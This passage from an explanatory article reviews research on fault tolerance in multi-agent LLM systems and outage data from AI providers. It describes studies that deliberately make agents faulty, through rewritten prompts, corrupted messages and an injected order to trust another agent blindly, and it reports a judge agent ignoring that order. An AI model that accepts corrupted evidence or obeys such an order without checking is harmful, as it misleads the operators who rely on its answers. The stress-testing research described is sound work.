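The flat teams did better with handoff faults because their final agent also received the evidence through a direct link, which branches off before the point where the fault occurs. When the handoff message was lost, 584 runs that failed with a sequential team succeeded with a flat one, and none changed from success to failure, a gain of 66.5 percentage points. When the message was corrupted, the gain was 42.3 points. For faults in the request or the observation, the designs differed by less than a point, because both paths then depended on the same missing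 information.

Much of the flat team's 50-point advantage in the main experiment comes from where the faults occurred. Five of the six faults hit the handoff, the only place where the flat team has a spare path. In a separate paired comparison with two faults at the handoff and three elsewhere, its advantage averaged about 22 points.

A chance to look again can also make up for a lost message. The shop-administration tasks show this well, because agents there move through several pages. These are the success rates with one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

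| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence handoff | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Sequential and hierarchical teams lost an observation in 110 runs. In 82 of those runs, the agents received a table of data after the loss, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. After a lost handoff, no agent in these teams used a tool again.

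For some tasks, a run counted as a success only if the final agent received the expected evidence and gave the right answer. One forum run gave the correct answer but counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing. Checking only the answers would produce higher success rates, but the stricter rule might suit a freight company that wants a source for every price.

The most harmful fault also varied by task. In flat teams, corrupted evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of programming runs. Incomplete evidence caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of programming runs.

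The extra path in flat teams did little to reduce silent failures. Among matched runs with complete detection records, sequential teams failed 94.6% of the time and flat teams 32.1%, but silent failures made up 17.6% of all sequential runs and 16.6% of all flat runs. An operator who switched to the flat design would therefore have far fewer failures overall, but almost all of the reduction would be in obvious failures.

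Changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19.3% to 27.0% for changing the team to the flat design.

### Protection needs a good copy of the evidence

Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. *Execution protection* resends lost messages and discards duplicates. *Evidence protection* checks the content of a message and fetches the information again if something is missing or inconsistent.

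Execution protection prevented 67.9% of the 106 failures in the unprotected system, and evidence protection prevented the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Execution protection raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but had little effect when evidence was damaged. Evidence protection raised success from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete.

A further test shows where protection stops working. The researchers corrupted the evidence on more and more of its routes, with 18 runs in each condition:

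| Where the corruption strikes | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and every replacement sent | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path to the final agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every path was corrupted, neither protection nor the flat design prevented any failures. The freight system's stale price resembles the case in the bottom row, since every path to the price ended at the same stored page. The carrier's booking system would have provided a path that avoided that page.

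Success rates can also miss errors that happen to do no harm. In one test, flat teams without evidence protection completed every run that had an injected fault, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs. Evidence protection removed these errors without changing the success rate. That improvement would matter if the second path later failed.

In fault-free runs, checking before fetching again avoided two web requests that an always-fetch policy would have made, or 13% to 15% of the total.

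### Why another study ranked hierarchical teams first

Huang and colleagues reached a different ranking in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in each team unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions so it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested six systems on programming, math, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones.

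(The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, one for each way of introducing errors, and doesn't reconcile them with the 5.5%. The ranking was the same for both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.)

The two studies use the same labels for different designs:

| Label | Zhou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential or linear | A single chain | A single chain |
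| Flat | A chain with a second path for the same evidence | Agents that talk back and forth as equals |
| Hierarchical | A supervisor with one worker | A leading agent that hears several agents on the same question |

In each study, the design that tolerated faults best gave the final agent a second source. One of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems has two debaters and a judge, so if one debater is wrong, the judge can still get the right answer from the other. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' supervisor receives output from only one worker.

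The two studies also injected different faults. Zhou and colleagues damaged good evidence on its way to another agent, so a second copy was useful. Huang and colleagues corrupted the agent that produced the work, so a second path from that agent would deliver the same mistake, and only an independent answer would help.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but a proper test would give each kind of team both kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues' comparison also covers few systems. Two of the six handled only programming, so on the other three tasks one system represented all linear teams and another represented all flat teams. The differences may therefore come from those particular systems rather than from how the teams are organized.

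The effect of a fault also depends on which agent is faulty. In the hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was a debater or a problem solver, never the judge. In two other systems, Huang and colleagues found that programming scores fell further when they corrupted the agents that assign work (to 22.0 and 25.3) than when they corrupted the agents that carry it out (to 26.8 and 29.3, respectively). A hierarchy may be a poor choice if the leader is the agent most likely to fail.

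In a more extreme example, from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected one strong agent and six faulty ones in a star network, where every message passes through the central agent. On questions about the safety of requests, 94% of the agents' final answers were right when the strong agent was in the center and 34% when it was at the edge, although the network had the same shape in both cases. The test used only ten questions, so the exact figures mean little.

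Huang and colleagues also tested a "Challenger" instruction for agents to question the messages they receive, and an "Inspector" agent that reviewed and corrected every message. In one linear system, an agent with corrupted instructions cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

### MCP-Injector: faults based on real bug reports

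Most experimenters use their own judgment to choose which faults to inject. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and colleagues tried to base their mix of faults on what users and programmers report. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through MCP, and had 57,240 threads after removing duplicates, build problems and discussions in other languages.

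GPT-4o classified each thread by what went wrong and how long the problem persisted. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely (κ was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence). Most threads did not describe failures at all. The final profile came from the 13,824 that described a usable one:

| Property | Share of the profile |
|---|---|
| Permanent: recurs on every call until somebody fixes it | 91.3% |
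| Intermittent: comes and goes | 8.0% |
| Transient: happens once and disappears | 0.75% |
| Explicit error message | 71.2% |
| Wrong or invalid content | 19.1% |
| Late reply or none | 9.7% |

(The first three rows add up to 100%, as do the last three, apart from rounding.)

The researchers then built MCP-Injector, software that sits between an agent and its tools and produces faults in these proportions. They ran 25 tasks with two models, three agent frameworks and three random seeds. They tested each combination without the software, with it switched on but idle, and with it injecting faults, for 1,350 runs in total.

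The average task-completion score, graded by a language model, fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the software idle to 3.23 with faults, a ratio of 0.40. Agents finished 93% of their runs with faults and 98% without, a ratio of 0.95. The faults therefore mostly reduced the quality of the answers agents delivered.

This test was very severe. The software drew a fault from the profile at the first tool call, and if the fault was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. An agent whose tools all return errors has no alternative path and can at best report the failure, but the grading gave little credit for that. One agent explained that its map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero. Another did its unit conversions from memory instead of calling a tool and scored 9.3.

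The larger model showed no clear advantage in tolerating faults. Under injected faults, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B kept nearly identical shares of their normal scores. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these shares runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could still have a large advantage. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

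With injected faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller model finished 95.6%. About half of that gap was also present without faults, and the rest could be chance. In the runs it finished, the larger model gave slightly better answers (3.68 against 3.26).

### Does persistence explain the gap between 0.40 and 1.00?

Eight of the 15 models in Rabanser and colleagues' study scored a perfect 1.00 for fault robustness. The persistence of the faults may explain the difference. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time, but retrying doesn't help when the fault is permanent.

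The number of faults that reached the agents also differed greatly. In Rabanser and colleagues' test, software handled most faults before they reached the agent, and only about 2% of tool calls reached it as failures. An agent making ten calls therefore had about an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. With MCP-Injector, 395 of the 450 runs in the fault condition had at least one fault, usually from the first call onward.

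The MCP-Injector data can't isolate the effect of persistence, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were not permanent. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and one measured whether the answers were right while the other graded how well the agents did the job.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents cope less well with faults that persist. In the *AgentCheck* tests, retrying let the weakest agent pass every case with a timeout but hardly helped with stale data, which persisted. The agents in the MCP-Injector runs also seemed poor at recognizing persistent faults. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no agent correctly concluded that a fault was permanent. The agents tended to blame their own parameters and try a slight variation, or switch to another tool that was also broken.

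So fault persistence probably explains a good part of the gap, along with how many tools fail at once. Researchers could measure the effect of persistence by running the same agents on the same tasks with the same error messages, varying only whether the error clears after one call.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) used a mixture that included more temporary faults. The benchmark distinguishes faults that a retry can fix, such as timeouts and dropped connections, from those it can't, such as stale data. Gupta injected faults into roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls and compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also write a critique of their failures before trying again.

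| | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Faults encountered | 47 | 52 |
| Recovered | 38 (80.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |
| Extra tool calls after a fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Gupta concludes that the simpler design recovers better, but the two designs may be equally good. Even if we treat the faults as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6-point difference runs from about −3 to 31. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. Reporting the extra tool calls is useful because it gives at least a rough idea of how much work recovery took.

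### MAS-FIRE: fifteen faults and four levels of tolerance

Broken tools and lost messages are only some of the things that can go wrong in a team. *MAS-FIRE* covers 15 types of fault, which its developers inject by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or redirecting messages:

| Category | Faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that can't work; a missing constraint or other critical information |
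| Memory | Lost history; more context than the agent can handle |
| Reasoning | Invented facts |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter; wrong format |
| Configuration | Confused roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| Instructions | Contradictory request; vague request |
| Communication | Messages in a loop; repeated messages; messages to the wrong agents |

The developers also sort tolerant behavior into four levels, according to what makes it possible:

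- *Mechanism:* the design of the system includes retries, voting or a loop in which a critic sends work back.
- *Rule:* ordinary code handles a known problem, for instance by deleting duplicate messages.
- *Prompt:* an agent's instructions keep it in its role or tell it how to handle an unclear case.
- *Reasoning:* the model notices a contradiction or works out what is missing.

The right repair depends on the fault. Code can delete duplicate messages every time, so there is no reason to rely on a model to notice them. But code that checks only the format of a price list will accept a believable wrong price, so the system needs either a reasoning agent or an independent source to catch the error.

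The developers tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using the matched score. MetaGPT, a sequential team, kept over 93% of its successes under communication faults. Zhou and colleagues tested different faults, so their apparently opposite result for sequential teams does not contradict this one. MetaGPT's code can filter out the unwanted messages that loops, repeats and misdirected copies add, but no filter can restore a message that never arrived.

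Planning faults cut MetaGPT's score to as low as 44%, while Table-Critic, which has a critic that sends work back for revision, stayed above 89%. This feedback loop may explain the difference, as the developers claim, but the tasks could also account for some of it, since MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables.

In one test, the developers told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's work without checking it, then put errors into that work. The system kept 6.3% of its successes with GPT-5. It kept 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, which is weaker on ordinary tasks, because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked the work anyway. In this test, following instructions well made the system less fault-tolerant. Operators can't rely on this behavior as a safeguard, though, because the same judge might also ignore a good instruction.

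*MAS-FIRE* also measures how often a tolerant behavior starts, how often it fixes the immediate fault, and how often the task then succeeds. For faults in tool use, systems always fixed the immediate fault once a retry or similar mechanism started, but the final success rate could be as low as about 61%. When the injected fault was an order to trust blindly, the prompt-level defense counted as active in 100% of runs, even in two systems that never succeeded, so a defense can count as active without accomplishing anything.

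### MA-Mesh: replacing an agent that fails

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, combine several of these ideas in a system that repairs itself. Each agent gets a proxy, a piece of software through which all its messages pass. The repair works like this:

1. Another agent's proxy checks the output against what that role is supposed to deliver. A proxy checks its own agent's work if no other agent has that job.
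2. If the output falls short, the agent gets feedback and tries again.
3. After too many failed attempts, or if the agent doesn't respond in time, a separate agent creates a replacement with a refined description of the role.
4. The replacement takes over without a reorganization of the whole team.

The researchers terminated agents, scrambled their prompts and damaged their outputs, and then did all three at once. They compared MA-Mesh with Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector, using GPT-4.1 mini for both. The ratios below come from dividing accuracy with all three faults by accuracy with none:

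| Benchmark | MA-Mesh: accuracy | Ratio | Challenger and Inspector: accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop applications | 75.3% → 65.7% | 0.87 | 68.1% → 1.6% | 0.02 |
| Websites | 59.7% → 49.8% | 0.83 | 45.3% → 0% | 0 |
| GAIA | 32.7% → 24.4% | 0.75 | 30.1% → 3.7% | 0.12 |
| Science questions | 67.7% → 61.5% | 0.91 | 65.2% → 16.3% | 0.25 |

The Challenger and Inspector had recovered nearly all of the lost performance in their original test, where every agent was still running. Correcting bad messages doesn't replace the work of an agent that has stopped.

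MA-Mesh's repair relied on both checks by other agents and replacement. With all three faults on the website tasks, removing the checks reduced accuracy from 49.8% to 17.6%, removing replacement reduced it to 4.1%, and removing both reduced it to zero.

Replacing an agent helps most when the agent itself is faulty. On GAIA, MA-Mesh's lead over the Challenger and Inspector averaged about 13 points across the four tests with faulty agents. When the tools failed or gave unreliable responses, the lead was only 4.6 points, probably because a replacement agent uses the same tools.

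Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results also assume the proxies and the agent that creates replacements never fail. They report that, with all three faults, the system identified between 90% and 96% of faulty agents, but that figure ignores false alarms, so a system that replaced every agent would score 100%. MA-Mesh took 4.5 minutes per run on average and its rival took 8.3, but these are total running times rather than recovery times, and they also depend on how many agents work in parallel.

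### From injected faults to failure rates

Fault injection estimates how often a system fails *given* a particular fault. To predict failures in service, an operator also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If fault i strikes rᵢ times per 1,000 jobs and the system tolerates a share cᵢ of those cases, then

failures per 1,000 jobs = r₁(1 − c₁) + r₂(1 − c₂) + …,

assuming that faults don't strike the same job together. Here is an example for the freight system, with invented numbers:

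| Fault | Times per 1,000 jobs | Share tolerated | Failures per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 50 | 98% | 1 |
| Stale price | 5 | 20% | 4 |

Fault injection can provide only the values in the third column. If stale prices were one-tenth as common, they would cause 0.4 failures and timeouts would become the bigger problem, even though the system's fault tolerance would be the same.

The fault rate also largely determines whether a flat team design is worth having, because the company would pay for its extra messages on every job, however rare faults were. Suppose that faults like those in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment struck one job in 1,000, and every other job succeeded. The flat team would complete 99.95% of its jobs and the sequential team 99.90%. If the faults struck every second job, the figures would be 76.5% and 51.7%.

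Basing the faults on bug reports solves only part of this problem. Iannillo and colleagues say that their profile gives the relative frequency of *reported* failures, not the rate of failures in operation. People have little reason to report a timeout that disappeared on the second attempt, so permanent faults are probably overrepresented. The researchers compare their profile with a study of 520 software faults in space missions, in which 61.4% were consistently reproducible, still a majority but well below the 91.3% in their profile.

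An operator could count the timeouts in a month of traces and use the result for the second column. Traces don't show which prices were stale, so to estimate how often that happens, someone at the freight company would have to compare each price in a random sample of past recommendations with what the carrier was charging that day.

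## Outages and repair times in deployed AI services

Fault injection can't show how often faults occur in deployed systems, but the companies that run AI services publish some of that information. Most agent systems use a language model rented from one of these companies and send the model a request each time an agent has to choose an action. If the model service goes down, every agent that depends on it stops.

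A provider's availability figure mostly measures whether the service returns answers, not whether they are correct. If the freight system answers 99.5% of the dispatcher's requests and 95% of those answers are correct, its availability, measured as the share of requests answered correctly, is 0.995 × 0.95, or about 94.5%.

### Three components at 99.5%

Suppose each freight quote needs the model service, the search tool and the database that holds the shared memory, and each of these is available 99.5% of the time. The chance that all three are working depends on whether their outages overlap:

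| How the outages relate | All three working | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 98.50% | 32.4 hours |
| They are independent | 0.995³ = 98.51% | 32.2 hours |
| They always coincide | 99.50% | 10.8 hours |

When outages share a cause, a job that needs every component loses less time, because three simultaneous outages stop it for no longer than one would. But shared causes make backups less effective. If two model services are each 99.5% available and fail independently, both are down at once for only about three minutes in 90 days. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company that hosts both, they are down together for about 67 minutes.

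### What the status pages show

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had reported on their public status pages up to August 2024. These are the results for five of the eight services. The time between failures runs from the start of one incident to the start of the next:

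| Service | Recovery time, mean | Recovery time, median | Time between failures, mean | Time between failures, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 2.56 h | 1.23 h | 5.6 days | 2.0 days |
| ChatGPT | 3.64 h | 1.32 h | 4.0 days | 2.0 days |
| Anthropic API | 2.81 h | 0.77 h | 5.2 days | 2.1 days |
| Claude | 3.16 h | 0.93 h | 4.8 days | 1.7 days |
| Character.AI | 3.95 h | 1.00 h | 8.7 days | 3.9 days |

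(An API is the connection through which other companies' software, including agents, uses a model.)

Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT fails less often than Claude because its median time between failures is longer. Its mean is shorter, however, and the mean is the better guide here because the number of failures in a long period is roughly the period's length divided by the mean time between failures. The ranking of the two APIs by recovery time also depends on which average is used, since OpenAI's has the longer median but the shorter mean.

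The same data give at least three different availabilities for ChatGPT:

| What counts as downtime | Availability | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident, until OpenAI marks it resolved | About 96% | 82 hours |
| Every outage, partial or major | 99.36% | 14 hours |
| Major outages in full, partial outages at 30% of their length | 99.66% | 7 hours |

The last row follows OpenAI's method. The 30% weight may be reasonable for the average user, but an agent system among the affected customers loses service for the whole period.

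Recovery times in this study start when the provider announces that it is investigating. On April 10, 2024, user complaints about ChatGPT began rising at around 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, identified the problem at 20:39, released a fix at 20:49 and declared the incident over at 20:56. The official duration is three hours, nearly all of it spent finding the cause. Counting from the first rise in complaints would add almost half an hour. About 12% of the reports contain only a "resolved" entry, so they give no duration.

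Averages over the whole day may also overstate a service's availability during working hours. Incidents peaked between 08:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays. If all the downtime of a service with 99.5% availability fell within a 40-hour working week, the service would be available for only 97.9% of working hours.

More recent availability figures are in the same range. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. By early September, the 90-day figure had risen to 99.5%, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. OpenAI reported 99.94% for its APIs and 99.64% for ChatGPT.

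A notice on OpenAI's status page, shown with *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), warns that the availability figures combine all models, subscription tiers and types of error. If a provider had ten equally popular models and one was down for one day in a 90-day period, the combined availability would be 99.9%, but customers of that model would have had only 98.9% availability.

User complaints suggest that AI services became less reliable between early 2025 and early 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes a study by Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects such complaints. Ookla counted the days on which a service had more than ten times its own median number of complaints. It found six such days across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. But Claude had almost no complaints at the start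 of the period and far more users by the end, so some of its later days may have crossed the threshold because of growth alone.

### Do providers fail together?

A company's services often have outages at the same time. In Chu and colleagues' data, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services. Switching from one Anthropic service to another during an outage would therefore have done little to help an agent system.

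Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. Their data leave some doubt about this, because ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days but on 24% (7 of 29) of the days when Claude had one. The difference could be due to chance, or to both services failing more often on weekdays.

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents within a few hours. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, also lists Gemini, but Notebookcheck found no official outage notice for it. ChatGPT's incident ran from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC and Claude's longer one from 13:26 to 16:16, so they overlapped for 78 minutes. If ChatGPT's and Claude's outages were independent, their reported availabilities imply that they would overlap for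 an average of about three minutes in 90 days.

An average of three minutes could also mean one long overlap every few years, so that comparison is less damning than it looks. Minor incidents are more likely to coincide, and OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July. News reports blamed a shared Microsoft data center region, but Notebookcheck found no record of a failure there that day, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause. Shared causes do exist, and Ookla traces some disruption of AI services to failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in October 2025.

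### Incidents inside Microsoft

Status pages contain little information about causes, and only 6% of the reports in Chu and colleagues' data came with a postmortem. Two studies by researchers with access to Microsoft's internal records describe causes in more detail.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, along with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services:

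| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, rather than monitoring software | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigation, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Mitigation (stopping the harm, even if the underlying cause remains) took about 1.7 times as long in the AI services as in the other services, although the paper's discussion section gives the figure as 1.83. Improvised fixes, which tend to be quick, ended 55% of incidents in the other services but only 22% in the AI services. This explains at most part of the gap in mitigation time, because AI incidents took longer within every type of fix.

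Another likely reason is that the AI services were immature. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The gap may have narrowed since.

The researchers studied causes in a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed records. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' incorrect use 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. Engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code, since rolling back a recent update or changing a setting is usually faster.

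In 14.5% of these incidents, the service returned an invalid answer without an error message. Worn-out graphics processors (GPUs), for example, could produce gibberish. Silent failures are probably more common than this, because a wrong answer enters an incident database only after somebody notices and reports it.

### 156 serious incidents in three months

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, looked only at inference, the work of running a finished model to answer requests. They classified all 156 high-severity incidents on one Microsoft platform from April to June 2025:

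| Category | Incidents | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty machines, badly configured deployments |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faulty rollouts, misconfigured alerts |

Automatic alerts caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. In 48% of incidents, engineers only watched, often because the problem resolved on its own. They changed code or configuration in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and rerouted traffic in 4%.

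Time to mitigation here is measured from onset, so it includes detection. Its 75th percentile was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May, so roughly a quarter of May's incidents took more than two days to mitigate. These times are far longer than the typical recovery on a status page, but the two aren't directly comparable. They are measured from different starting points, and 96% of these incidents affected a single endpoint (an address that serves one model), so most customers may have noticed nothing.

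In one case study directly relevant to agents, the front of the system sometimes reported a timeout to the customer during a long request, even though the model later finished the work successfully. This resembles the bank's lost confirmation. Engineers reduced these timeouts by sending the answer in pieces as the model produced it, which kept the connection active. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

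### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Outages are easy to notice compared with a gradual loss of quality. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Onset | First reports | Diagnosis | Repair | Onset to repair |
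|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 | Soon afterwards | Anthropic knew of the change, and later judged it a mistake | April 7 | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | No date given | Took more than a week | April 10 | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | No date given | Broader tests, by April 20 | April 20 | 4 days |

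Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, within days of the first change, but initially could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Users noticed a problem long before anyone identified all its causes. For the first change, most of the delay came from deciding whether a faster but less thorough agent counted as a failure.

The deletion bug is the clearest case of a silent failure. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In those sessions, the agent lost older reasoning on every later turn and kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

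The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality. A drop that small is hard to detect. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, for instance, a test would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, and Claude Code kept replying. A monitor that counted failed requests would have missed all three problems.

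InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. An operator could track the ratio of research to edits daily, but as with any measure of drift, someone would have to check whether the work was worse.

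The episode may have ended later than the table shows. According to InfoQ, another user found the brevity instructions still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them.

An earlier episode shows that a provider can also be late to mark an incident resolved. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them corrupted some output between August 25 and September 2. Anthropic's status entry for all three bugs, *Model output quality* (2025), stayed open until September 17.

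### Recovery time objectives

A *recovery time objective* is the longest time an organization is willing to wait for service to return after a given kind of failure. It is a target, so it can be strict even if past recoveries were slow. An operator who wants ChatGPT's role in a system restored within an hour would need a fallback, because half of the ChatGPT incidents in Chu and colleagues' data took OpenAI longer than 1.32 hours to resolve.

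Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes guidance for companies that run agents. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends a separate objective for each failure scenario, with dashboards to track them and regular exercises to test them. It places this at the fourth of five levels of maturity, above having automatic fallbacks for every outside service. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* adds how to rehearse:

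1. For each scenario, write down which fallback should start, how much loss of quality is acceptable and how long recovery may take.
2. Inject the fault at least once a month, outside the live system.
3. Block new versions of the software that fail the test.
4. Every quarter, hold a "game day" on which staff practice responding to deliberate failures under time pressure.

One scenario for the freight system might be an outage of the model service. The fallback could be a second provider, the acceptable loss could be slower but equally accurate quotes, and the objective could be ten minutes. If both providers are down, the dispatcher needs written instructions for getting quotes by telephone. AWS warns against storing such instructions in a system that depends on the agents, because nobody could read them while the agents were down.

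The guidance is sensible, but it includes no evidence of how much it shortens recovery, and AWS sells the recommended tools. Monthly exercises also provide limited assurance, because a system that misses its objective one time in five has a 7% chance of passing twelve in a row.

The objective also needs a defined starting point. If the clock started at detection, the freight company would have met a one-hour objective despite three days of wrong prices. AWS's examples of faults to inject are throttling, failed machines and broken network links, which are usually obvious when they occur. The company would have to add a stale price list to the exercises and set a limit on how long it takes to detect.

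A fallback can also meet the time limit while giving worse answers. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* therefore recommends comparing output quality after a recovery with output quality before the failure. This is closer to the correction criterion than checking whether the agents are running again.

### Failures that providers can't see

A model provider receives separate requests and usually cannot tell which belong to the same job or whether the job succeeded. In the freight case, every request to the model could have succeeded on Monday, and the provider had no reason to doubt the €61 in the text it received. Provider records would also not show that a message was lost between two agents, or that a team had agreed on a false estimate.

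Provider data can't show how many jobs an outage disrupts. Suppose a service is 99.5% available and each job makes 100 requests over an hour. If the failed requests are scattered at random, 39% of jobs will have at least one. If all the downtime comes in a single 10.8-hour outage every 90 days, only about 0.5% of jobs will. Retries would let most of the affected jobs finish when failures are scattered, but few of them during the long outage.

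Agents can also recover much earlier or later than the provider. A system that switches to another model may be working again seconds after a three-hour outage begins. Another system may save a half-finished price comparison to shared memory during a five-minute outage and rely on it for days.

To time these episodes, the operator has to match the provider's incident times with traces that follow each job across all its agents, tools and message queues. AWS notes that tracing often stops when one component passes work to another through a queue, so engineers have to piece the logs together by hand.
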